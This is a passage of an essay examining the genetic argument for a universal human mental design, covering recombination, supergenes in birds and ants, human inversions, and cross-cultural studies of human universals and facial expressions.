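With 50 genes, nearly every gamete is a mixture, and about 97% carry between 18 and 32 of the X alleles. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, Yudkowsky says two such designs would usually assemble "in scrambled form" and concludes that a species cannot consist of New Humans and Old Humans living side by side. Even on the generous assumption, only about one person in 1.8 million would have a working design.

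A rare design is just as hard to maintain. If it needs two unlinked genes, people with one copy of each must have twice as many children as other people to keep the combination from dying out, and each additional gene doubles that multiple. A design that needs n genes therefore requires 2ⁿ⁻¹ times as many children, which is 32 times as many for six genes and about 560 trillion times as many for fifty.

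Two equally common designs would not stay equally common either. The balance is unstable, as it is for any pair of genes that depend on each other, so a small lead gained by chance would grow. One design would take over, unless the two groups stopped interbreeding and became separate species.

With two genes, by contrast, half of all gametes carry a complete set, and moderately strong selection or close linkage might maintain both designs. Tooby and Cosmides accept that adaptations that depend on one or at most a few genes can differ between people, and give adult milk digestion as an example. They describe the destructive power of recombination as proportional to the number of loci, but each additional gene halves the chance of a complete set, so the argument is weak for two or three genes and overwhelming for fifty.

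The calculation depends on the number of genes that *differ* between the designs, which may be much smaller than the number needed to build either one. A mechanism could require a thousand genes and still exist in two versions that differ at three of them, and recombination would do little to prevent it. To exclude this case, Tooby and Cosmides need their premise about engineering, that a few changes to an interdependent system can only adjust it or break it, unless one of the changes works as a switch. This premise is plausible for engines but less certain for organisms, because some genes control the activity of many others, so a change in one of them can alter many parts together. Nobody knows how many genetic differences it would take to turn one mental design into another.

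### One layout, different materials

If recombination favours a uniform design, it is puzzling that people differ genetically as much as they do. Sexual reproduction is also puzzling, because it gives a child a new and untried mixture of genes instead of the whole working design that a clone inherits from its parent. And if everybody had the same genes, mixing them would be pointless, like swapping identical parts.

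Tooby and Cosmides explain both facts by parasites, including disease-causing microorganisms. A microbe may go through nearly a million generations during the life of one large host. In that time it can adapt closely to the host's proteins, and it would be equally well adapted to any clone of that host. A sexually produced child has a new combination of proteins, so the microbes have to adapt again. People with rare proteins also have an advantage, because most parasites have adapted to the common ones. This form of balancing selection lets a population accumulate different alleles at a great many loci.

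To show why this doesn't spoil the design, Tooby and Cosmides describe three houses with the same rooms in the same places, one built of wood, one of brick and one of stone. Termites that eat the wooden house cannot eat the others, and ants that tunnel through the mortar of the brick house cannot digest wood. Proteins are the body's building materials, and selection can vary them enough to hinder a parasite while each organ goes on doing its job.

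The different versions of a protein will not all work identically, though. Proteins also build and run the brain, so Tooby and Cosmides expect this variation to produce small differences in almost every measurable feature of the mind, from reflexes and tastes to verbal skill and the threshold for anger. They compare the effect to placing 10,000 microscopic lesions at random in each of several identical brains, along with a few larger ones. The small lesions represent ordinary genetic variation, and the larger ones represent occasional disruptive mutations. They predict that the differences will be greatest in the features that matter least for reproduction.

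Tooby and Cosmides also use parasites to explain Lewontin's finding. People catch diseases from their neighbours, so differing from them is useful, and alleles that arrive from elsewhere have an advantage because they are locally rare. This would keep variation high within groups and make the groups similar to each other. However, ordinary migration produces the same pattern, so Lewontin's finding is weak evidence for the parasite explanation. In the standard model of populations that exchange migrants at random, one or two migrants per population per generation are enough to keep about 85% of the variation within populations, as Lewontin found.

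### Parasites, chance and harmful mutations

In 1990, Tooby and Cosmides wrote that there was far more protein variation than random changes in neutral alleles could explain. But according to *Temporal challenges in detecting balancing selection from population genomic data* (2024), the neutral theory displaced widespread balancing selection as the main explanation and has since gained wide support. The theory treats most variants as harmless alleles drifting towards fixation or loss. *Balancing selection on genomic deletion polymorphisms in humans* (2023) describes a similar mainstream view, that most common variants affecting the body have had a negligible effect on reproduction, while those with a measurable effect tend to be rare because selection is removing them.

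Balancing selection occurs in humans, and some of the best evidence comes from defences against disease. The review *Inferring Balancing Selection From Genome-Scale Data* (2023) cites an estimate that 0.37% to 0.6% of the human genome examined, and between 1% and 8% of protein-coding genes, show signs of long-term balancing selection. Extremely old cases are very rare outside a few regions such as the ABO blood group gene and the MHC, a cluster of genes that help the immune system recognise infected cells. In *A new test suggests hundreds of amino acid polymorphisms in humans* (2022), Soni, Vos and Eyre-Walker compared variants that populations share with variants found in only one population. They found some evidence that balancing selection maintains hundreds of protein-changing variants, a small number compared with the millions of sites at which any two people may differ.

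These estimates could be too low, because current methods have little power to detect balancing selection that began recently. *Characterizing the detectable and invisible fractions of genomic loci under balancing selection* (2026) also points out that a modest number of balanced loci could account for a disproportionate share of the differences in survival and fertility. Parasites need not be the cause of balancing selection. *Diverse functions associate with non-coding polymorphisms shared between humans and chimpanzees* (2022) links some very old variants to the immune system but others to uric acid, addiction and risky behaviour. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* (2026) proposes that balancing selection has preserved variants related to language because of a trade-off with safe childbirth. Part of its evidence is an excess of alleles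 at intermediate frequencies, which a high mutation rate could also produce.

Harmful mutations are the other main source of lasting differences. Suppose a gene has 1,000 DNA letters at which a change does mild harm. With one copying error per 100 million letters, about one new copy of the gene in 100,000 has such a change. If carriers have 1% fewer children, the harmful copies accumulate until selection removes them as fast as mutation adds them. This balance lies at a frequency of

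μ/s = 0.00001/0.01 = 0.1%

where μ is the mutation rate for the gene and s is the cost to carriers. If the same were true of 20,000 genes, each present in two copies, the average person would carry about 40 mildly harmful versions. Tooby and Cosmides's comparison with scattered lesions therefore works without any parasites.

Geneticists have not settled how much each process contributes. *Simple scaling laws control the genetic architectures of human complex traits* (2025) reports that many variants with small effects influence most complex human traits, a pattern that does not point to parasites in particular. *Maintenance of quantitative genetic variance in complex, multitrait phenotypes* (2022), a study of fruit flies, says that the debate between competing models of such variation has no clear resolution. Li and Berg (2026), in *Background selection in recombining genomes and its consequences*,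 still consider the ultimate sources of variation in fitness an open question.

The parasite theory now looks like a good explanation for variation in some immune genes but a doubtful one for most other genetic variation. Psychological unity doesn't depend on the theory. People can share the same design even if it is built from different materials, whether parasites, chance or copying errors produced the differences, and neutral variants by definition don't harm a working design.

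### How many mechanisms the mind contains

The recombination argument applies to any complex adaptation, whatever it does. If the mind were a single all-purpose learning device that took a thousand genes to build, that device would also have to be nearly universal. The argument therefore doesn't support the further claim that the mind consists of many specialised mechanisms, such as those for choosing mates, detecting cheats or learning a language. People with the same general learning device might acquire very different desires, whereas a shared set of specialised mechanisms would give them more of the same desires and fears.

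Tooby and Cosmides argue that the mind is specialised because human ancestors faced many different problems. A heart pumps blood and a liver removes poisons, and neither could do the other's work. Likewise, they say, the procedures for choosing food would be no use for choosing a partner. In 1992 they compared the mind to a computer program with hundreds or thousands of specialised subroutines and said that general mechanisms were too weak to do most of what people do.

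The main objection is that problems need not correspond one to one with mechanisms. Lloyd and Feldman, in *Evolutionary Psychology* (2002), take this point from Shapiro and Epstein, who accused Tooby and Cosmides of confusing mental processes with the tasks they serve. One process may serve several tasks, as a hand can dig, throw and carry, and reusing a process may be more efficient for an organism than building another.

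Bolhuis, Brown and colleagues (2011), in *Darwin in Mind*, add evidence that some learning is general. They cite the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which describes how an animal comes to expect one event after another. In its simplest form, the change in the strength of the expectation, V, on each occasion is

ΔV = k(λ − V)

where λ is the strength that the actual outcome supports and k is the speed of learning. Learning is fast while the outcome is surprising and stops when the animal fully expects it. The rule has helped to explain foraging in honeybees, avoidance learning in goldfish and reasoning about causes in humans. Bolhuis and colleagues also point out that many psychological processes involve widely spread and interconnected parts of the brain, which is hard to reconcile with a mind made up mostly of separate modules.

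They also dispute the lesson that Tooby and Cosmides drew from computing. By 2011, engineers were building driverless cars with general statistical tools that combined information from many sources. Large language models have since weakened that lesson further, because one general training method equips them to translate, write programs and answer questions. But they learn from far more words than a child ever hears, so their success does not show that children learn this way.

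Tooby and Cosmides had already answered part of this objection in 1992. They allowed that the mind may contain general mechanisms alongside specialised ones. They also proposed a test they called the solvability criterion, which requires that any proposed mechanism be able to produce what people actually do from the information they have. Someone who believes that children learn grammar through reward and punishment, for instance, has to show that this procedure would arrive at a grammar from the speech children hear. Calling something "learning" or "imitation" doesn't meet the test, because neither word specifies a procedure.

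The test is fair, but specialised mechanisms have to pass it too, and one that passes is only a candidate, since a different mechanism might do equally well. The test also has to be applied to one ability at a time, so it cannot establish in advance that most of the mind is specialised. Bolhuis and colleagues consider both kinds of mechanism compatible with evolutionary theory and treat their relative importance as a question for experiments.

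Critics have also attacked universality directly. Lloyd and Feldman cite the wide variation within populations in most measured behavioural traits, including cognitive ones, and Bolhuis and colleagues conclude that humans have no uniform genetic programme. Tooby and Cosmides agree that people's genes differ in ways that affect thought. Such differences would count against their argument only if they amounted to separate designs, and a wide range of test scores doesn't show that.

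Development poses a more serious difficulty. Bolhuis and colleagues note that the brain has too many connections for genes to specify its wiring in detail, so experience must shape much of it. Tooby and Cosmides also hold that developmental programmes rely on stable features of the environment, and that a large enough change in either genes or environment will change the result. Two people with the same genes for a mechanism could therefore develop different versions of it if their environments differed in relevant ways. Recombination makes the genetic contribution uniform, but only comparisons between people raised in different conditions can show whether the adult mechanisms are uniform too.

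## Alternative designs within one species: sexes, switches and supergenes

Biologists use the word "morph" for each distinct design within a species, such as male or female, caterpillar or butterfly. Most morphs develop from a genome that the whole species shares, so they are consistent with the argument that recombination keeps a species to a single design, even though they seem to contradict it.

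### One genome, several designs

Tooby and Cosmides point out that genes don't stay in one kind of individual. Apart from those on the Y chromosome, all of a man's genes have been in women in earlier generations, and all of an infant's genes have been in adults. A sterile ant worker has no offspring, so the genes that build workers reach the next generation only through queens and males. Every individual therefore carries the developmental programmes for several designs, and some signal determines which one runs.

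In humans, a gene on the Y chromosome called SRY switches development to the male programme. Other researchers identified it later in 1990, after Tooby and Cosmides had named an older candidate, the gene for the H-Y antigen, a protein that can make a female's immune system reject male tissue. In *Male development of chromosomally female mice transgenic for Sry*, Koopman, Gubbay and colleagues (1991) inserted a short piece of DNA containing the mouse version of SRY into embryos with two X chromosomes. Some of the embryos developed testes and male bodies, which shows that a female mouse has nearly all the genes needed to build a male. These males were sterile, partly because sperm production needs other genes on the Y chromosome.

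The switch can also be environmental. Alligator eggs that incubate at about 33°C produce mostly males, and eggs a few degrees cooler produce females. In the red-eared slider turtle, cooler eggs produce the males. Cold increases the activity of one gene, which helps to activate a second gene that starts male development (Falk 2026, *Sexes Are Polymorphisms*). In one species of fern, hermaphrodite plants release a chemical that makes young plants nearby develop as males.

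Insect castes usually depend on the environment too. For example, diet makes a female ant a worker or a queen. Age is a simpler case because everyone goes through the designs in the same order. A child already has the genes for an adult body, and puberty activates them.

### Why cues should be more common than genetic switches

Tooby and Cosmides expect selection to use environmental cues more often than genetic switches, especially for behaviour. A genetic switch fixes at conception which design an individual will develop, regardless of the environment it is born into. An environmental cue allows the same person to become aggressive if others exploit peaceful people, or peaceful if others punish aggression.

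A simple calculation shows when a cue is worth having. Suppose two environments are equally common and the right design for each gives an advantage b over the wrong one. A genetic switch set at random is right half the time. If a cue is right with probability c, and the machinery for detecting it costs k, the cue is better when

(c − ½)b > k

If having the right design raises fitness by 10% and the cue is right 70% of the time, selection favors using the cue as long as detecting it lowers fitness by less than 2%.

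Genetic switches have the advantage when no reliable cue exists, or when the body must start developing one way or another before it can sample its surroundings. A mammal's sex organs, for example, form in the womb, before information about the outside world is available. Tooby and Cosmides thought that behaviour could usually be adjusted after such information arrived, so they expected genetic switches for personality to be rare, though they did not rule them out.

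### Jealousy as a mechanism everyone carries

A conditional strategy is a mechanism that everyone has but only some circumstances activate. Tooby and Cosmides use sexual jealousy as an example. They suppose that the human mind has a mechanism that monitors for signs of a partner's infidelity and, when it detects them, triggers a coordinated response of suspicious thoughts, distress, and efforts to keep the partner and drive off rivals. Someone who never encounters such signs may never feel jealous, but they think this person is about as unlikely to lack the mechanism as to lack a pancreas.

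Lasting circumstances can make people with the same mechanism differ for years. A woman who knows that her husband is having an affair may stay jealous for as long as it lasts. Circumstances can also change how much evidence it takes to trigger jealousy. Tooby and Cosmides imagine a man who is less desirable as a partner than his wife and so becomes jealous on slight evidence. His wife's reassurances may not help. If unequal desirability predicted infidelity among human ancestors better than reassurances predicted fidelity, selection would have favored a mechanism that responds to the inequality. A previously secure husband might become jealous just as easily after losing his job.

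Experience in childhood might set a mechanism for life. Tooby and Cosmides cite Draper and Harpending's proposal that girls use a father's absence as a cue to what kind of society they are growing up in. Where men have several wives and invest little in each child, a girl would do better to start having children early. The evidence is weaker than the reasoning, because an absent father also passes on his genes. If impulsive men leave more often and have impulsive daughters, absence and early motherhood will be correlated even if girls don't use absence as a cue.

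A person who never feels jealous may have an inactive mechanism for jealousy, so the theory can be tested only if it specifies which cue should produce which change.

Tooby and Cosmides suggest that the switch for sex also gives the jealousy mechanism a male or female form, so that men may be more troubled by a partner kissing someone else, and women by a partner giving a rival expensive gifts. Sagarin, Martin and colleagues (2012), in *Sex differences in jealousy*, combined 47 samples in which people rated their distress at sexual and emotional infidelity. The sexes differed in the expected direction, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. This supports the prediction about averages, but a difference of this size could as easily come from one mechanism with slightly different settings in men and women.

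### Is sex the only exception?

In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, Yudkowsky calls sex the "single allowed exception" to psychological unity. He reasons that two complex designs can evolve around a switch gene only if that gene stays polymorphic for a long time. Normally the better design would replace the other before then. Males and females can both persist because neither can drive the other to extinction.

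Every child has one father and one mother, so if males make up a quarter of the adults, the average male has three times as many children as the average female. Whichever sex is rarer has more children on average, which brings the numbers back towards equality. Yudkowsky adds that the sexes will diverge only in traits where selection pulls them in opposite directions. Otherwise, selection on one sex changes both, and he gives male nipples as an example.

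This reasoning identifies a condition that sex meets, but other switches can meet it too. Any pair of designs can persist if each does better when rare. Tyler made this point in his comment on the essay, with examples from other species, and Falk argues that no genetic, developmental or evolutionary principle separates the sexes from other polymorphisms. Whether sex is the only exception *in humans* is therefore an empirical question. (Age is an exception of a different kind, since nobody has to be a child permanently.)

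### How different are men and women?

Most measured psychological differences between the sexes are small. Hyde (2005), in *The Gender Similarities Hypothesis*, reviewed 46 meta-analyses and found that 78% of the differences were no larger than 0.35 standard deviations. With a difference of 0.35, a random member of the higher-scoring sex outscores a random member of the other sex about 60% of the time. Differences in throwing speed, physical aggression and attitudes to casual sex were larger.

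Studies of sex differences in the brain seem to conflict. Joel, Berman and colleagues (2015), in *Sex beyond the genitalia*, examined scans of more than 1,400 brains and picked out the regions that differed most between men and women. Most brains were mixtures, and fewer than one in ten was at the male end in all of these regions or at the female end in all of them. But Ryali, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning models reveal replicable, generalizable, and behaviorally relevant sex differences*, trained a neural network on recordings of brain activity from about 1,500 young adults, and it identified their sex correctly more than 90% of the time.

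Both results can be true, because many small differences add up. If 100 independent measures each differ by 0.3 standard deviations between the sexes, together they separate the averages by 0.3 × √100 = 3 standard deviations. That is enough to classify 93% of people correctly by sex, even though any one measure is a poor guide and nearly everyone has a mixture of "male" and "female" values.

So an accurate classifier doesn't show that men and women have different mental designs. Tooby and Cosmides's stricter test for a morph is whether its traits fit together in a way that suits a particular function. Reproductive organs pass this test easily, but the brain studies don't apply it. Adult brains also reflect upbringing, so these studies cannot separate the effects of a genetic switch from those of different experiences. For most mental mechanisms, the evidence fits a shared design with different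 settings at least as well as it fits two designs.

### How an inversion keeps genes together

Sex determination leaves the recombination argument intact as long as the switch is small and everyone carries the rest of the genes. Species in which two morphs differ at a hundred or more genes are a more serious challenge. Tooby and Cosmides wrote that linkage between 20 or more interacting genes "is simply not observed", and held that differing sets of genes cannot, even in principle, code for alternative designs within a species. Geneticists have since found several animals in which different forms of behaviour are associated with supergenes, large blocks of linked genes inherited as a unit.

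The usual cause is an inversion, a stretch of chromosome that has broken out and gone back in the wrong way round. When an animal makes eggs or sperm, the two copies of each chromosome line up and exchange matching segments. If one copy has its genes in the order A-B-C-D-E and the other has A-D-C-B-E, the inverted parts can't line up properly. An exchange within them typically produces chromosomes that lack some genes and have others twice, and embryos with these chromosomes usually die. The surviving offspring have inherited one complete arrangement or the other.

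Animals with two copies of the same arrangement have no such problem. Recombination therefore continues between matching copies but almost stops between the two different arrangements. An allele inside the inversion is then almost always inherited with other alleles from the same arrangement, and a hundred genes pass to the next generation as though they were one.

Complex differences can also evolve step by step this way. A new inversion needs only a small advantage to spread. Later mutations inside it can spread among its carriers because they work well with the alleles already there, even if they would be harmful in other members of the species.

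### Ruffs, sparrows and fire ants

The ruff, a wading bird, has three types of male, and a male's type is fixed for life. Independents fight for small display courts and wait there for females. Satellites have pale plumage and display alongside an independent as his subordinate, mating when he is distracted. Faeders are small, look like females and mate by stealth. According to *Distinct space-use patterns are associated with alternative reproductive tactics in lekking ruffs*, satellites make up about 10–20% of wild ruffs and faeders 1–2%.

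An inversion of 4.5 million DNA letters determines the type. It contains no more than 125 genes, according to *Gene Expression Modification by an Autosomal Inversion*. The inversion arose about 3.8 million years ago and still exists in faeders. The satellite version came from a rare exchange between the inverted and normal arrangements. Loveland, Zemella and colleagues (2025) date this exchange to 70,000 years ago in *A single gene orchestrates androgen variation underlying male mating morphs in ruffs*. An earlier review, *How inversion variants can shape neural circuitry*, gave about 500,000.

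Loveland and colleagues investigated why independents have a lot of testosterone in their blood, while satellites and faeders have little testosterone but plenty of androstenedione, a weaker hormone. One gene in the inversion, HSD17B2, makes an enzyme that converts testosterone into androstenedione. Among nine males tested, this gene was very active in the blood of satellites and faeders and almost inactive in that of independents. In laboratory tests, the faeder version of the enzyme also processed testosterone more than three times as efficiently as the independent version, and changing a single amino acid in the independent version doubled its efficiency.

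Unexpectedly, the testes of satellites and faeders contained seven to eight times more testosterone than those of independents. These males probably make plenty of testosterone, which sperm production needs, and break it down once it enters the blood, so little reaches the rest of the body, including the brain. The link from enzyme to aggression is a good inference, but nobody has yet altered the gene in a living ruff to see whether its behaviour changes.

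Researchers have done the corresponding experiment in the white-throated sparrow, a North American songbird. Birds with white head stripes are more aggressive, and birds with tan stripes give more parental care. White-striped birds carry one copy of a supergene, formed by inversions about two million years ago, that spans about 100 million DNA letters and over 1,000 genes. One of its genes makes a receptor for the hormone oestrogen. Merritt (2020), in *A supergene-linked estrogen receptor drives alternative phenotypes in a polymorphic songbird*, reduced this gene's activity in the brains of white-striped birds, and their aggression fell to the level of tan-striped birds.

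In the fire ant *Solenopsis invicta*, a supergene affects how colonies are organised. Some colonies have one queen and attack ants from other colonies. Others tolerate several queens, which carry one copy of the supergene. *A Y-like social chromosome causes alternative colony organization in fire ants* (Wang, Wurm and colleagues, 2013) reported 616 genes in the region where recombination had stopped. *Selfish genes* (Keller and Ross, 1998) reported that workers with the supergene in multi-queen colonies kill queens that lack it. Stolle, Pracana and colleagues compared the genomes of 365 males from several fire ant species and concluded that the supergene evolved in one species and spread to others through interbreeding (*Recurring adaptive introgression of a supergene variant that determines social organization*, 2022).

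| Species | Size of the region (DNA letters) | Genes | Behaviour affected | Animals with two copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruff | 4.5 million | about 100 | male mating tactics | die |
| White-throated sparrow | about 100 million | over 1,000 | aggression and parental care | survive, but are rare |
| Fire ant | about 13 million | 616 | number of queens accepted | die |

### What keeps both forms in the population

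An inversion prevents the two sets of genes from mixing, but one set can still replace the other unless balancing selection favours each arrangement when it becomes rare. In the ruff, part of the balance comes from the inversion breaking an essential gene at one end. A bird with two inverted copies doesn't survive, so the inversion can never completely replace the original arrangement.

It would still disappear if carriers of one copy had no advantage. Suppose they leave h more offspring, as a proportion, than birds without it. The inversion's frequency then settles at

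h/(1 + 2h)

A 10% advantage gives a frequency of about 8%, with roughly 15% of adults carrying one copy. That share is within the range for satellites, so even a modest advantage could maintain them.

Females carry the inversion too, and it can harm them. Giraldo-Deck and colleagues (2022), in *Intralocus conflicts associated with a supergene*, found that captive faeder females laid less often, laid smaller eggs and lost more young than independent females. The inversion can persist only if males make up for this. If faeder females had 20% fewer surviving young than other females, faeder males would need at least 20% more than other males. Giraldo-Deck and colleagues inferred a male advantage from this requirement but did not measure it.

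The sparrows' choice of mates maintains both forms. White-striped birds nearly always pair with tan-striped ones, which is why Maney, Merritt and colleagues (2020) describe the species as having four sexes in *Inside the Supergene of the Bird with Four Sexes*. If only a quarter of the birds were white-striped, all of them could find partners, but two thirds of the tan-striped birds could not. Each mixed pair has one parent with a single copy of the supergene and one with none, so half its young are of each type, just as half of human children are boys. In seaweed flies, by contrast, individuals with two different arrangements of the supergene do best, according to Enge, Mérot and colleagues (2023) in *A supergene in seaweed flies modulates male traits and female perception*.

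Supergenes also tend to accumulate harmful mutations, because without recombination, selection can't easily separate those mutations from the useful alleles around them. McGrath (2023), in *Highlight*, reports surprisingly little of this accumulation in the ruff's supergene, which may help explain how it has lasted so long.

### Does a supergene contain a design or a switch?

These cases refute the claim that linked sets of genes cannot underlie alternative designs. How far they refute the broader argument depends on what the linked genes do. An inversion includes every gene between its two ends, whether or not the genes work together, so the roughly 100 genes in the inversion do not necessarily all contribute to the difference between a satellite and an independent.

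The hormone experiments suggest that a few genes cause much of the difference between the morphs. In both birds, a gene in the supergene changes the action of a sex hormone, which affects many other genes that all members of the species carry. A conference abstract, *Dissecting the transcriptomic basis of behavioural differences between male morphs of ruffs*, attributes modest changes in the activity of hundreds of genes in the brain to changes in this single enzyme gene. A faeder resembles a female, and every male ruff already has most of the genes for a female's size and plumage. This evidence suggests that the supergene acts partly as a complicated switch.

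But some supergenes appear to hold several cooperating parts. In Alpine ants, one supergene determines whether colonies have one queen or several. De Gasperin, Blacher and colleagues (2024) found in *A supergene controlling social structure in Alpine ants* that it also affects how well each sex disperses. A queen has to travel if she founds a colony alone, but not if she joins an existing one. Falk describes related ants in which the region without recombination has expanded to include genes for small queen size, which is useful only in multi-queen colonies. Selection seems to have gathered traits there that suit one another, which Tooby and Cosmides did not expect.

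In simulations, morphs can persist even when the genes that differ between them are scattered across the genome. Flanagan and Alonzo (2024), in *Supergenes are not necessary to explain the maintenance of complex alternative phenotypes*, simulated a species in which males either court or don't, and either care for their young or don't. Between 8 and 64 genes contributed to each trait, and a male courted if the summed effects of his courtship genes exceeded a threshold. In conditions that favoured variety, courting and non-courting males each made up about half the population after 12,000 generations, whether the genes were scattered or grouped in a supergene.

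Their title claims more than the simulation shows. In most runs all the surviving males cared for their young, so the two types differed in only one trait. Males that differed in both traits persisted in only a few runs, all with tightly linked supergenes. The model also includes the ability to court from the start, so scattered genes only had to determine whether a male used it, not produce it. The simulation shows that many genes together can act as a switch, which is consistent with the 1990 argument, but it does not support the idea that scattered genes could maintain two separately built designs.

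### Inversions in humans

Humans have one obvious supergene, the Y chromosome, which also largely stopped recombining with the X after a series of inversions. The rest of the genome has many smaller inversions. Porubsky, Höps and colleagues (2022), in *Recurrent inversion polymorphisms in humans associate with genetic instability and genomic disorders*, found 729 inversions in 41 genomes, most of them short. Researchers interested in behaviour have concentrated on two long ones, named after their positions on chromosomes 17 and 8.

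The inversion at 17q21.31 covers about 900,000 DNA letters. Stefansson, Helgason and colleagues (2005), in *A common inversion under selection in Europeans*, estimated that its two forms separated as much as three million years ago. The rarer form makes up about 20% of copies in Europeans and is rare in Africans and almost absent in East Asians. In Iceland, women who carried it had slightly more children, which suggests that selection has acted on it. The inversion at 8p23.1 covers about four million letters, and both its forms are common. This stretch of DNA has flipped more than once, so its two forms have had less chance to build up separate sets of alleles than the forms of the ruff's inversion have.

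Okbay, Baselmans and colleagues (2016), in *Genetic variants associated with subjective well-being, depressive symptoms, and neuroticism*, found 11 places in the genome associated with neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel low. Both inversions were among them, but each accounts for less than 0.1% of the differences in neuroticism between people. Even at 0.1%, if the two forms were equally common, people with two copies of one form would differ from people with two copies of the other by only about 0.09 standard deviations on average.

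The inversions are also associated with brain shape. Wang, Makowski and colleagues (2023), in *Chromosomal inversion polymorphisms shape human brain morphology*, studied 35 common inversions in 33,018 adults. The inversion at 17q21.31 had a stronger association with cortical shape than any other common variant. An association with brain size or shape doesn't show that there is a different mechanism, and people with two copies of either form of the 17q21.31 region lead ordinary lives.

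A human counterpart of the ruff's supergene would be a single block of DNA that separated people into groups with distinct sets of coordinated behaviour. If it were common, studies of this size would detect it easily. The largest known candidates instead shift the average for a trait by a small fraction of its ordinary range. A very rare supergene, or one whose effects nobody has measured, could still have gone undetected.

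## The search for traits found in every culture

If complex mental mechanisms are nearly universal, as the genetic argument predicts, they still need not produce the same behaviour in every society. Tooby and Cosmides explain why in *The Innate versus the manifest* (1989), using the biologist Ernst Mayr's distinction between closed and open behaviour programmes. A closed programme ignores the environment and so produces much the same behaviour in everyone, while an open programme takes in information from the environment, so its results vary. A search for universal behaviour can therefore find only closed programmes.

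A search for traits found in every culture can miss a shared mechanism. Everyone's skin thickens under sustained friction, for example, but only people who do certain kinds of work have calluses. The search can also lead researchers to infer a mental mechanism without good reason. Every known people cooks food, probably because cooking is an old and useful invention that people took with them wherever they settled. That explanation doesn't require a mental mechanism for cooking.

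### Brown's Universal People

The anthropologist Donald Brown compiled the best-known list of human universals, which he presented as a description of an imaginary tribe, the "Universal People". In *Human Universals (1991)*, an essay about his book of that name, Brown (2017) recalls that he started as a relativist and lost a bet against a colleague, Donald Symons, who claimed that some sex differences in sexual behaviour were universal. In the early 1980s, other researchers overturned some famous supposed exceptions to universals. For example, Benjamin Lee Whorf had claimed that the Hopi of Arizona had no sense of time, but Ekkehart Malotki's fieldwork showed that they did.

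Brown (2004), in *Human universals, human nature & human culture*, defines a universal as a feature found among all peoples known to ethnography and history, so far as anyone has examined the record. His examples include grammar, gossip, reciprocity, facial expressions and a wariness of snakes. A universal may be a feature of societies rather than individuals, so he could count dance even though some people never dance. People also need not be aware of a universal. Some peoples have no concept of grammar, although every language has a grammar.

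Brown distinguishes several kinds of universal:

| Kind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | occurs among all known peoples | grammar |
| Near | has a few known or suspected exceptions | making fire |
| Conditional | always accompanies some other trait | if customs favour one hand, they favour the right |
| Statistical | occurs in unrelated societies more often than chance would explain | a word for the pupil of the eye that means "little person" |
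| Universal pool | every society chooses from the same limited set | the distinctions that kinship terms make, such as sex and generation |

The 1991 list leaves out near and conditional universals. According to the note introducing *Donald E. Brown's List of Human Universals*, which Steven Pinker printed in *The Blank Slate* (2002), it consists mainly of "surface" universals that ethnographers had noticed in behaviour and speech, and omits deeper features of the mind that only theory and experiments reveal. The list therefore mostly records manifest psychology. Brown acknowledges that some entries, such as cooking, are purely cultural.

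Brown also acknowledges weaknesses in the evidence. Nobody can check every society, few researchers have sampled societies rigorously, and the original reports come from different observers who often left out relevant details. If 1% of societies lack a trait, a researcher who checks 60 unrelated societies has a 55% chance of finding no exception. The researcher would need to check about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding one. Brown says he would now reconsider one entry, the Oedipus complex.

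### Darwin's questionnaire and Ekman's photographs

Facial expressions are the most thoroughly studied candidate for a universal. They are also a good test case, because the usual theory is that a closed programme produces them. The entry on human universals at LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, derives psychological unity from the genetic argument, then says that joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise have the same facial expressions in every known culture.

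Darwin made the first systematic attempt to check. In 1867 he sent a printed list of sixteen questions to missionaries, colonial officials and others living abroad, and received thirty-six replies. He asked them to rely on fresh observations rather than memory, and used the replies as part of his evidence in 1872. But his questions suggested the answers he expected. In the first, for instance, he asked whether people express astonishment by opening their eyes and mouth wide and raising their eyebrows.

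A century later, the American psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen went to the highlands of Papua New Guinea to study the Fore, many of whom had seen no films and very few outsiders. *Constants Across Cultures in the Face and Emotion* (1971) reports their tests of 189 adults and 130 children. A translator told each adult a short story, such as one about a person whose child had died, and the adult chose the matching face from three photographs of Westerners. Guessing would produce the predicted choice 33% of the time. The adults chose the predicted face 92% of the time for happiness, 84% for anger, 81% for disgust, 79% for sadness and 68% for surprise. For fear the rate was 80%, but it fell to 43% when one of the other photographs showed surprise.

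Ekman also asked some of the Fore to show how they would look in such situations, and showed the recordings to American students. In the figures he published in 1972, the students identified happiness 73% of the time and sadness 68%, but surprise only 27% and fear 18%, about the rate expected from guessing among six emotions. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, a review from February 2026, says that the Americans recognised these expressions with high accuracy, which is true of only some of them.

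### What people see without a story

Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014), in *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal*, argue that the stories and emotion words used in such experiments produced much of the apparent universality. They found only six published experiments comparing Westerners with people from a remote culture. Only the four that gave participants a word or story to match produced robust evidence of universality. In one of the other two, people simply said what they saw in each face.

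A viewer who could tell only whether a face looks pleasant or unpleasant (its valence) and calm or excited (its arousal) could still use a story to pick the expected face. Suppose this viewer hears about a dead child and sees a smile, a scowl and a pout. The smile is too pleasant and the scowl too excited, so the viewer would always choose the pout without seeing sadness in it. *Beyond Valence and Arousal* (2025) makes the same point about this kind of test.

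But elimination doesn't explain all of Ekman and Friesen's results. Given a frightened, an angry and a sad face, the same viewer can rule out only the sad one and would pick the frightened face half the time. The Fore picked it 80% of the time when surprise was not among the choices. Some of the difference may come from the story, in which a woman is alone in her house with a wild pig in the doorway. A listener might look for a face that is staring at something.

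Gendron and colleagues ran a test without the stories. They gave 36 photographs of six people posing five emotions and a neutral face to 54 Himba, semi-nomadic herders in north-western Namibia, and to 67 visitors to a Boston museum. Half the participants sorted the faces into as many piles as they liked, so that everyone in a pile felt the same emotion. The other half first heard a list of six words for emotional states.

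Without hearing the words, the Americans produced roughly the predicted piles and the Himba did not. When asked what was in their piles, the Americans used an average of 4.45 words for specific emotions and the Himba used 0.81. The Himba more often described what a face was doing, such as laughing or looking at something. Hearing the words brought both groups closer to the predicted pattern, but considerable differences remained.

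In *The fear gasping face as a threat display in a Melanesian society*, Crivelli, Russell and colleagues (2016) found a more specific disagreement in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea. The researchers, who spoke the local language, showed 36 adolescents six faces and asked them to point to the person who felt a given emotion. The adolescents could also answer that no face fitted or that they didn't know.

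| Emotion | Fore adults choosing the predicted face from three | Trobriand adolescents choosing it from six |
|---|---|---|
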